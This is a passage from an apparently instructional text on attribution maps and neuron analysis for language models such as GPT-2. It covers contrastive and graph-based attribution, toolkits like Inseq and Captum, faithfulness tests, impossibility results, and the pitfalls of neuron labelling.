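Contrastive maps may be more useful when many are compared. Yin and Neubig used sentences from Wikipedia to compute maps for common target words against 10,000 possible foils each, then grouped the foils whose maps looked alike. When the target was "he", the words "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group, which suggests that GPT-2 uses similar evidence to rule them all out. To get gender right, the model often relied on names such as "Veronica" and other gendered words. When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the maps often highlighted a gender-neutral name or a name or pronoun of the opposite gender elsewhere in the text. Such words may explain one type of confusion, and an investigator can test this by replacing the highlighted name and checking whether the pronoun changes.

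### Five choices that fix what a map means

"Why did the model write *she*?" and "Why *she* instead of *he*?" are both reasonable questions, but they produce different maps. Nguyen argues that attribution in general depends on the question in this way. Two maps of the same output can disagree without either being wrong, and a map published without its settings has no definite meaning. Nguyen lists five settings, whose initials spell SCOPE, and calls a complete set of them an attribution contract. The example in the last column is GPT-2 XL's answer "1564" to the prompt about Shakespeare's birth, which the model wrote as "15" and then "64".

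| Setting | What the investigator decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Which number to explain | The logit of "64", or its probability |
| Conditioning | Which inputs stay as they are and get no credit | "15", or nothing |
| Output | Which part of the text to explain | "64", or the whole of "1564" |
| Process | How the model produces text | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | Which inputs can get credit | The prompt alone, or the prompt and "15" |

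The choice of process depends only on the type of model. Some language models start with a fully masked text and fill in the gaps in any order. For these, an investigator might ask which stage determined the answer.

The settings that most often cause trouble concern the model's own words. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", Integrated Gradients gives most of it to "Le chien est", since a French sentence that begins this way is likely to continue with an adjective. If the investigator applies the same method to the same text but makes those three words ineligible for credit, the credit goes mainly to "black", even though the three words are still in the input.

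Nguyen measured how much this matters by asking OLMoE-1B-7B the first 120 questions of a public test set, with answers limited to at most 16 tokens. Integrated Gradients was applied to the logit of every answer token. On average, the model's generated tokens received 29 per cent of the attribution, counting positive and negative scores alike. The question received 25 per cent and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to the formatting tokens that mark chat turns, much of it to a single token at the start of the input that carries no content.

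Suppose a model summarises a document and inserts a false statement. A map of the false word gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary and hardly any to the document. The map correctly shows which words helped to predict the false one, but the summary's earlier words may themselves depend on the document. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the document played no part and the error came from the model's own text. To find out whether a passage in the source misled the model, the investigator has to keep the generated words fixed and give credit only to the document. If the passage did mislead the model, the source needs correcting, whereas an error that came from the model's own text calls for a change in how the model generates text.

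Excluding the generated tokens from the attribution increases the prompt tokens' shares, and in Nguyen's experiment it also changed their order. The rankings with and without the generated tokens had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and they shared only a little over half of their top five tokens.

Changing nothing but the score had a similar effect. Rankings based on the logit and on the log-probability of the same token had a correlation of 0.57. For the logit and the probability it was 0.62, and for the log-probability and the probability it was 0.47. This may seem odd, since a token with a higher logit than its rivals also has a higher probability. But attribution depends on slopes, and the slope of the log-probability involves every token in the vocabulary:

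slope of ln p(she) = slope of z(she) − (p₁ × slope of z₁ + p₂ × slope of z₂ + …)

The part in brackets is an average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A word such as "said", which raises the logits of many plausible tokens together, can score highly on a map of the logit and much lower on a map of the log-probability. The formula is equivalent to averaging the contrastive maps for "she" against every possible foil, with more weight on the likely foils. When no particular foil stands out, a log-probability map is therefore often a better default than a logit map. The slope of the probability itself is the slope of the log-probability multiplied by p(she). For gradient times input, that multiplier is the same for every input token and cancels when the scores are converted to percentages. It changes along the path of Integrated Gradients, so maps of the probability and the log-probability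 can rank the input tokens differently.

Nguyen also checked the rankings by changing the input. In a deletion test, the software removes the highest-ranked tokens one by one and records how fast the explained score falls. In an insertion test, it starts without those tokens and puts them back. Over 12 positions, the Integrated Gradients ranking did better than random orderings for 91 per cent of the explained tokens in deletion and 78 per cent in insertion. Maps with a large completeness error did only slightly worse than the others (correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). A map can therefore have a large completeness error and still rank tokens usefully, although beating a random order is a low standard. These figures, like the 29 per cent, come from short factual answers by one small model, and Nguyen tested only Integrated Gradients.

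### Following influence through the generated text

Excluding the generated tokens from attribution avoids the self-attribution fallacy but loses information. When GPT-2 XL predicts the "64" of "1564", the prompt affects the prediction both directly and through the already generated "15". A map that keeps "15" fixed shows only the direct effect.

Walker and Ewetz designed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to cover both routes. It begins with an ordinary map for every generated token, in which the prompt and all earlier generated tokens can receive credit. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales each map so that its scores add up to 1. It then passes the credit given to generated tokens back to the tokens that influenced them, until all of it reaches the prompt.

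Say the map for "15" gives 0.6 to "Shakespeare" and 0.4 to "born", and the map for "64" gives 0.1 to "Shakespeare", 0.2 to "born" and 0.7 to "15". These numbers are invented. CAGE splits the 0.7 in the proportions of the map for "15":

"Shakespeare": 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52

"born": 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48

Someone who ignored the 0.7 would conclude that "born" mattered twice as much as "Shakespeare". For longer texts, CAGE calculates all the influence at once. The scaled maps form a table A, in which each row shows how much influence one token received from each of the others. The total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Each power Aⁿ gives the influence along routes of n steps.

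Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, working with whole sentences to save computation. They combined it with five existing attribution methods and compared each combination with the usual practice of adding up only the direct influences. In one test the models solved word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and a good map of the final answer had to spread credit fairly evenly over the relevant ones. They measured the share of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal portion of the credit. CAGE increased this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. For Qwen 3 4B, with a method that deletes sentences and measures the fall in probability, the share rose from 0.191 to 0.442. With Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B it fell from 0.160 to 0.151, so CAGE did not make up for poor starting maps in that case. CAGE also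 did better than the usual practice in every deletion test on all three datasets.

Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified model of how influence spreads, and some of the simplifications matter for diagnosing errors. Because CAGE drops negative scores, a word that pushed against the output disappears from the map, as "uncle" should have in the earlier example, even though the word did affect the output. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the totals unstable. Because every row adds up to 1, CAGE also traces each generated token entirely to the prompt, even though the link between Shakespeare and 1564 is in the model's parameters. If the software picked "15" by an unlucky random draw, CAGE would still pass its influence back to the prompt as though the prompt had determined the choice.

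In one of their examples, a model had to list three of the facts in its prompt, and CAGE attributed the later items partly to the first item in the list. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model tracks which facts it has used so that it doesn't repeat them. Evidence of such tracking would be valuable for studying loops, but the first item might equally have influenced the later ones by setting the list's format. Changing that item and regenerating the rest would help separate the two explanations.

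### Inseq and Captum

Investigators can use an existing toolkit instead of programming these methods themselves. *Inseq* (Sarti and colleagues, 2023) introduced the toolkit and used it to expose gender bias in translation models and locate factual knowledge inside GPT-2. The toolkit offers gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, erasure-type methods and contrastive attribution. It runs on modest hardware. Its release notes describe a compressed copy of GPT-2 XL that needs less than 6 gigabytes of graphics memory for gradient times input. The toolkit is still under development, and version 0.7.1 came out on 6 March 2026, according to piwheels' *inseq*, a list of the package's releases.

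Inseq's contrastive function explains the difference between two probabilities. The simple ratio above comes from the difference between two logits, so the function's scores don't divide up the odds of "she" over "he". The toolkit can also compare a model's predictions with and without a piece of context. In an example from Ecosyste.ms, GPT-2 receives "George was sick yesterday. His colleagues asked him to come" and continues with "to the hospital". Inseq first finds that "hospital" is the generated word that depends most on the opening sentence, and then traces it to "sick". In long outputs, the first step helps narrow down which tokens are worth mapping.

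Captum is a more general library for models built with PyTorch, the software framework behind most research models. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes the text-generation functions added in version 0.7, and piwheels' *captum* dates version 0.9.0 to 17 April 2026. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, its gradient methods explain the log-probability of each generated token and of the whole sequence, while Ecco explains the logit. If Ecco and Captum produce different maps, the cause may therefore be this difference in score rather than a fault in either program.

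For questions about bias, Captum's most helpful feature is a text template in which the user chooses both the words to examine and their replacements. The example in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* is a sentence about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, which ends "His personal interests include". The replacements are Sarah, doctor, Seattle, Washington and "Her". Captum swaps the words in many orders and scores each by the average change it makes to the probability of the continuation, a method called Shapley value sampling. This avoids blank embeddings because the baseline is another readable sentence. It also extends the paired-prompt test to several attributes, so the user can see whether the name or the profession has more effect on the hobbies the model suggests. However, swapping "Dave" and "His" separately creates prompts in which Sarah has "his" interests, and the effect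 of that mismatch becomes part of both scores. Treating the name and the pronoun as a single feature prevents this.

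## Testing an attribution map and knowing its limits

Researchers call an attribution map plausible if it fits what people expect, and faithful if it matches what actually drives the model's output. A map that attributes "she" mostly to "nurse" is plausible, but it isn't faithful if GPT-2 wrote "she" because of a name three sentences earlier. Yin and Neubig's comparison with BLiMP mostly measured plausibility, because they used grammar rules to mark the word in each sentence that should determine the model's choice.

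Nobody has a list of the words that drove a prediction, so tests of a map's faithfulness are indirect. Researchers can randomize the model's weights and see whether the map changes, delete the highlighted words and see whether the prediction changes, or compare maps from several methods.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. Someone judging by eye could take either one for an explanation.

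Adebayo and colleagues' test starts with an attribution map from the trained model. It then replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map, and repeats this for each lower layer until nothing the model learned is left. The attribution method passes if its map changes substantially along the way, which they measured partly by the correlation between the old and new maps' rankings of the inputs. A map that stays the same can't help debug the model, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

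Plain gradients passed this test on image classifiers. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes, produced nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one. The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were mixed. In maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. Both methods multiply slopes by input values, so a pixel with a large value tends to get a large score whatever the slopes are.

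Ecco's scores are open to the same problem. If the slopes were independent random numbers averaging zero, with the same spread σ, the expected square of a token's score would be

σ² × (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₇₆₈²)

and the tokens with the longest embeddings would tend to rank highest in a model that had learned nothing. Ecco also discards the signs, which were what changed in the image experiments. Anyone who runs this test on GPT-2 should therefore compare signed sums as well. They should also leave the embedding table alone, because GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens and to score the next one.

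The test's result depends on how researchers set it up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and on these tasks guided backpropagation also passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result varies with how the software draws the random weights. It also suggests that random weights make the model's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map might change for that reason alone. A method that returned meaningless numbers computed from the weights would pass, so the test can rule out a method but can't confirm that a particular map is right.

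### Deleting and inserting words

The deletion and insertion tests from the previous section measure how fast the explained score falls as software removes a map's top-ranked words, or rises as it puts them back. A ranking passes if it does better than random orders. Nguyen adds that the test must match the question behind the map. It should remove only words that were eligible for credit, leave the fixed ones in place and measure the same score that the map explains. When a map explains a whole passage, the test should rescore the original passage, because letting the model write a new one changes the question. (As Nguyen's results showed, checking completeness is no substitute.)

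In an invented example, GPT-2 continues "Nurse Maria said" with "she", and the score being explained is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

| Words left in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| "Nurse Maria said" | 2.0 |
| "Nurse said" | 0.8 |
| "Maria said" | 1.4 |
| "Nurse Maria" | 1.9 |
| "said" | 0.1 |
| "Nurse" | 0.6 |
| "Maria" | 1.3 |

One map ranks "Maria" first, then "Nurse", then "said". Deleting "Maria" leaves a score of 0.8, and deleting "Nurse" as well leaves 0.1, for an average of 0.45. A second map ranks the words in the opposite order. Deleting "said" and then "Nurse" leaves 1.9 and 1.3, for an average of 1.6. Lower is better in this test, and the average over all six possible orders is 1.02, so the first map does better than chance and the second does worse. An insertion test, where higher is better, also favors the first map. Adding "Maria" and then "Nurse" to an empty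 prompt gives 1.3 and 1.9, for an average of 1.6.

The test is weakest in the rows near the bottom of the table. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, few of which open with the single word "said". When the score falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the model may have lost evidence about gender, or it may be responding to an out-of-distribution input, a fragment unlike anything in its training. Software can delete a word and close the gap, replace it with a placeholder, set its embedding to zero or stop the model from attending to its position, and each method distorts the input differently. A deletion test that zeroes embeddings also favors erasure maps, because the same operation produced them.

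### Comparing methods

An investigator checks for agreement by mapping the same token with several methods, keeping the other settings the same, and correlating the rankings. Similar rankings count in a map's favour, but methods often disagree. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) shows three methods giving different scores to the words of "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", though the model and its next word, "are", were the same each time.

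Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods can share a misleading property. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews one that affects most popular methods, which is that they can give credit to an input unrelated to the target. Suppose a thermometer reading x₁ is the true temperature plus an error, and a second instrument records only the error, x₂. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ gets the temperature exactly. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give credit to x₂ because the model uses it, even though the error has no statistical relationship to the temperature. The credit therefore doesn't show that x₂ is itself a clue to the temperature. Similarly, a word that every method highlights may only help a language model discount another word.

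Attribution maps can also differ between models trained in the same way. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of programs that classify heart traces, researchers trained the same type of model on the same data from different random starting points. All the models were accurate, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information and equally good models use them differently. Averaging over many models gives the overlapping features equal credit, so it no longer ranks them against each other. These results matter less for a question about GPT-2's published weights, which are a single model, but they are a good reason not to assume that a ranking found in GPT-2 holds in another model.

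### High plausibility with low faithfulness

Ding and Koehn measured plausibility and faithfulness separately in three types of language model. Two were older designs that read text step by step (an LSTM and a QRNN), and the third was a 16-layer Transformer, the same type as GPT-2. For one set of tests, the models read openings such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because". Ding and Koehn replaced each model's final layer with a small classifier that predicted only whether a feminine or masculine pronoun came next. This reduced the influence of other factors that affect word choice.

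A map counted as plausible if the highest-scoring noun of the predicted gender beat that of the other gender. For example, if the model wrongly predicted a masculine word after a sentence about a woman, a plausible map had to highlight a masculine noun. Two tests measured faithfulness. One replaced nouns with others of the same gender, such as "nun" with "woman", and checked whether the words kept similar scores. The other compared the map with one from a smaller model trained to imitate the original. The results below are for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over 30 slightly altered copies of the input. The last two columns are correlations for cases where the model predicted a feminine pronoun.

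| Model | Plausible maps | After replacing nouns | In the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.4% | 0.775 | 0.656 |
| LSTM | 98.4% | 0.560 | 0.071 |
| QRNN | 79.0% | 0.184 | 0.063 |

The LSTM's maps were almost as plausible as the Transformer's but barely resembled those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. Ding and Koehn take this as a failure of faithfulness because they assume that the imitator makes its decisions in much the same way. That assumption is doubtful, since Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that DistilGPT-2 did worse than chance on a task that GPT-2 small, the model it imitates, nearly always got right. The two models' maps may therefore differ and still be correct. The noun test is more convincing, though it also relies on an assumption, that the model treats "nun" and "woman" alike.

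A plausibility test can fail a map that accurately reflects how the model made its prediction. In one case, all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the verb's subject, although the model had correctly predicted a singular verb. The maps may reflect a shortcut that the model used. Ding and Koehn also built smaller Transformers with different depths and widths and found no clear pattern in the quality of the maps, so they recommend testing a method on the exact model under study. In a preliminary trial, scores based on vector length did much worse than signed sums, which is a reason to be wary of Ecco's default.

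### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how much damage deleting words does. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, one trained further on each classification task and the other given only general training to follow instructions. On film reviews, they altered between 10 and 50 per cent of the words in a sentence, starting with those a map ranked highest. They counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if it was less predictable to the model than 99 per cent of the original sentences. The table gives the share of such sentences for a map based on the size of the gradient.

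| What happened to the important words | Task-trained model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrote them (three versions) | 0.4–1.1% | 1.4–8.3% |
| Deleted | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Hidden from attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Replaced with a "mask" placeholder | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" placeholder | 0.6% | 97.5% |

Training on a single classification task makes a model less sensitive to the style of its input, so its probabilities no longer reflect the damage to the sentences. The task-trained model's low figures therefore don't mean that the damaged sentences were natural. For the instruction-trained model, the choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods performed best, except when a second model did the rewriting. The same caution probably applies to GPT-2, which wasn't trained on a classification task either.

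Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh base their own test on this rewriting. They hide the 10 per cent of a sentence's words that the map ranks highest, and a second language model fills the gaps with fluent text meant to reverse the prediction, for example from positive to negative. If the prediction doesn't change, they hide another 10 per cent, up to half the sentence. A more faithful map should need fewer replacements.

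With the task-trained model and the smallest rewriter, gradient size needed 33.5 per cent of the words on average, erasure 35.5, gradient times input 40.5 and a random order 44.6. Integrated Gradients needed 45.7, slightly more than random, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, few enough to leave a large completeness error even in simple functions. With the instruction-trained model, the averages ran from 40.8 to 44.7 per cent against 44.8 for random. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random order for that model. (Sentences that never changed label counted as 50 per cent, which makes the methods look more alike.)

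Fluent replacements depend on the second model's choices. That model can reverse a review's meaning by putting "not" in place of a word that had no effect on the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that their rewriting model might use such shortcuts, and they tested only classification.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Another approach removes words at random, using their attribution scores as probabilities. A sufficiency test is more likely to keep high-scoring words, so a word with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding nine times in ten and otherwise has it set to zero. The test measures how close the model's predictions stay to the original ones. A comprehensiveness test is more likely to remove high-scoring words, and measures how far the predictions move. Zhao and Shan (2024) ran both tests on six models in *ReAGent*, including GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL. No attribution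 method was best throughout, and many were close to random. Their own method, which replaces random groups of words with another model's guesses, performed best in most comparisons.

Those scores had a hidden bias because a map with higher scores keeps more of the text, as Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores therefore did better on the sufficiency test, with 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients. They also beat every other established method in the comparison.

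The correction raises all of a map's scores to a power, chosen so that every map keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, one map of a four-word prompt might have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2.6 words kept on average, while another has 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.8. Squaring the first map's scores gives 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.25, which also add up to 1.8, without changing the ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and summarise the results as the area under a curve.

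When the amount of text was controlled, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both of the main models tested, but no method dominated. Random scores averaged 0.427 on one model, compared with 0.459 to 0.505 for the attribution methods, and 0.365 on the other, compared with 0.419 to 0.467. Only gradient times input was in the top three for sufficiency on both models. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness. On one of the models, random scores did slightly better on comprehensiveness than gradient times input (0.499 compared with 0.493).

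Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the maps put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, an investigator who looks only at the three darkest words is relying on the part of the ranking with the least support. The earlier GPT-2 results come from the uncorrected scores, so they are a poor basis for choosing a method. The corrected test still sets embeddings to zero, which GPT-2 wasn't trained on.

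Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, learned by filling in words hidden at random, so a hidden word is a familiar kind of input for it. This removes a major objection to deletion tests for that model, but not for models like GPT-2 that have already finished training without hidden words.

### The impossibility theorem

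Better tests might identify a better method, but what some methods can reveal is also limited mathematically. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) considers a user who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if one feature increased a little. Its theorem makes four assumptions.

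1. The attribution method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline.
2. The method is linear. When a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The baseline is outside the small region that the user is asking about.
4. The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with simple straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

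Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy the first two. The theorem applies to any rule that chooses between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", using only the scores. The rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, plus its worst-case chance of being right when the second is true, can't exceed 1, the same total as a coin toss.

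The reason is easiest to see with one feature whose real input is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does elsewhere. Each function below joins the three points with straight lines and continues past 1 at the slope of its last segment.

| Function | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | Score | Behaviour near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Rising |
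| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | Falling |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Rising |

Functions A and B have the same score but opposite behaviour. Functions A and C behave identically near 1 but have different scores. If a rule outputs "rising" with probability p when the score is 1, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features, because a function like A or B can be built into one feature without changing the scores of the others.

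Since this is a worst case, trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

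Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient correctly detects whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. This is little help with text, because replacing "nurse" with "teacher" changes the embedding by a large amount. Their theorem about complete methods doesn't cover gradient times input, which isn't complete for a model like GPT-2, but that isn't evidence that gradient times input works. The proof also assumes inputs that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with enough possible values.

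Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a related conclusion for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small. Suppose the slope at an input is 2 and changes at a rate of at most 1. Increasing the input by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.2, give or take 0.005. If the slope could change at a rate of 1,000, the margin of error would be 5, and the gradient would be useless for predicting the effect.

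### Asking a narrower question

One reply to these results is that attribution fails when people expect too much of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many known failures to choices that researchers left unstated. Nguyen's attribution contract states such choices in advance. On this view, a map can be useful if the investigator asks a narrow question and then checks the answer by changing the input.

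The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it applies to conclusions drawn from the scores alone. Their recommendation is to define the task precisely and query the model directly. They also work out how many queries are enough to find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, the user tests a range of width δ, and the smallest change that matters is ε, then n random queries detect a sensitive model with probability of at least

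1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

A prompt of 300 tokens contains 44,850 pairs of tokens, too many to test by hand, so an attribution map is useful for choosing where to start. The investigator can then test, for example, whether replacing "nurse" with "teacher" lowers the log-odds of "she" over "he" by more than 0.5 when nothing else changes. This takes two runs of GPT-2. Since "teacher" has associations of its own, it's better to try several replacements. If the map ranked the wrong word highly, the test will usually show it. But a word wrongly ranked low may never be tested, so it's worth including a few low-ranked words chosen at random.

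### What a faithful map leaves unexplained

Even a map that passes all these tests only divides credit for a word the model wrote among the words in its context. If a model summarises a medical leaflet and omits a warning, there is no output token to explain. A contrastive map can use the first word of the missing warning as its foil, but the investigator must first notice the omission and decide where the warning should have gone. The map then shows which words favoured the text the model wrote over the warning, but not whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or had it and didn't use it. Mentioning the warning in the prompt and running the model again would show whether the model can use it when told, but not why the model omitted it unprompted.

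A map also doesn't show what knowledge the model drew on. If a copy of GPT-2 XL had learned that Shakespeare was born in 1654 instead of 1564, its answer could depend on "Shakespeare" and "born" to exactly the same degree as the original's, and a faithful map would then look the same. Similarly, a strong score for "nurse" doesn't show whether the model has stored a stereotype, an accurate statistic about the profession or a phrase from a particular web page.

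The map also doesn't show how the model calculated its output. For example, two cues, x₁ and x₂, might each be 1 when present and 0 when absent. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each cue a score of 0.5 for three different ways a model could combine them.

| How the model combines the cues | Scores | Output with both cues | Output with one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed: x₁ × x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
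| Each adds half: (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough: 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

We can tell these cases apart by removing a cue, but not from the scores. A map also can't show which property of a word mattered. In the study of heart traces, for example, a highlighted wave might matter because of its height, shape or timing. Similarly, the word "nurse" could affect a pronoun through its link with women or its position as the subject of the sentence.

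*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found the same limit when it sorted real language-model failures on four benchmarks. Some failures were visible in a map of the input, for instance when a model gave too little weight to a crucial word. Others appeared only in a graph that traced influence through the hidden states. Some, including many errors in numerical reasoning, appeared in neither. A map can correctly highlight the numbers in a sum even when the model adds them incorrectly, and the paper suggests that finding such a mistake may require tracing individual neurons.

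## Inspecting neurons and testing what they do

An attribution map may show that GPT-2 relied on "nurse" when it wrote "she". To find out what the model did with that word, an investigator has to look at the units between input and output. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and each has an activation at every token, so a 100-token text produces nearly 3.7 million numbers. Investigators usually record these activations, group neurons that behave alike, label them, estimate how much each one affected the output, and then change a few to see whether the output changes. Only the last two steps provide evidence about what a neuron does, because the first three show only when it is active.

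### Grouping neurons that fire together

Ecco uses non-negative matrix factorisation to group neurons. It starts from a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, as in this invented example with four neurons.

| Neuron | "She" | "thanked" | "him" | "warmly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Two patterns, called factors, account for the whole table. The pronoun factor has the values 2, 0, 1, 0 across the four tokens, and the other factor has 0, 1, 0, 2. Neuron A follows the pronoun factor exactly, B is three times the pronoun factor, C is twice the other factor, and D is the sum of the two. In matrix form,

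V ≈ W × H

where V is the table of activations, W holds each neuron's share in each factor, and H holds each factor's strength at each token. The software starts with a guess for W and H and adjusts them to bring their product closer to V, keeping every entry at zero or above. (It first has to set any slightly negative activations to zero.) Factors can therefore only add up and never cancel out, which makes them easier to read. The saving is large for a real model. DistilGPT-2 produces 1.84 million activations for 100 tokens, and ten factors reduce them to about 185,000 numbers, of which a person needs to look at only the 1,000 in H.

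Alammar extracted ten factors from the first layer's neurons as a model read a passage of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One factor was strongest on pronouns. Others were strongest at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which suggests that some neurons respond to a token's position.

These first-layer neurons may respond to "I" and "he" as individual words rather than to pronouns as a category, because the hidden state there is still close to the embeddings. The groups can also change with the number of factors, which the user chooses, or with the starting guess. Testing a second passage would show whether the same neurons still respond to pronouns, and changing their activations would show whether that response affects what the model writes.

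### Labels and their failures

To label a neuron, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, list the passages in which the neuron was most active, and look for what they have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short label. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the label alone, and the correlation between predicted and real activations was the label's score. The team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI, where the team worked, but the vast majority scored poorly.

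Even the highest-scoring labels were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) wrote new sentences to test 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored 0.8 or more. When a label implied that a neuron should be active, the neuron was active 64 per cent of the time. The labels covered only half of the words and phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

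The original score missed such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, the five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if at least one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label can still get a perfect score.

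Many neurons have no short label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The top passages can hide this, particularly if they all come from one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking objects out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who used only one of these collections would have been confident in a label that the others contradict.

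Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a unit, and in only 14 per cent of sets drawn at random. But the annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the units, so finding a pattern in a unit's top sentences doesn't show that the unit has a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this result to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction.

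The units in this experiment were the 768 numbers in BERT's final hidden state. These are less likely than feed-forward neurons to have individual meanings, so the result may exaggerate the problem for neurons. In any case, labeling a neuron on one collection of text and checking the label on another is an easy precaution.

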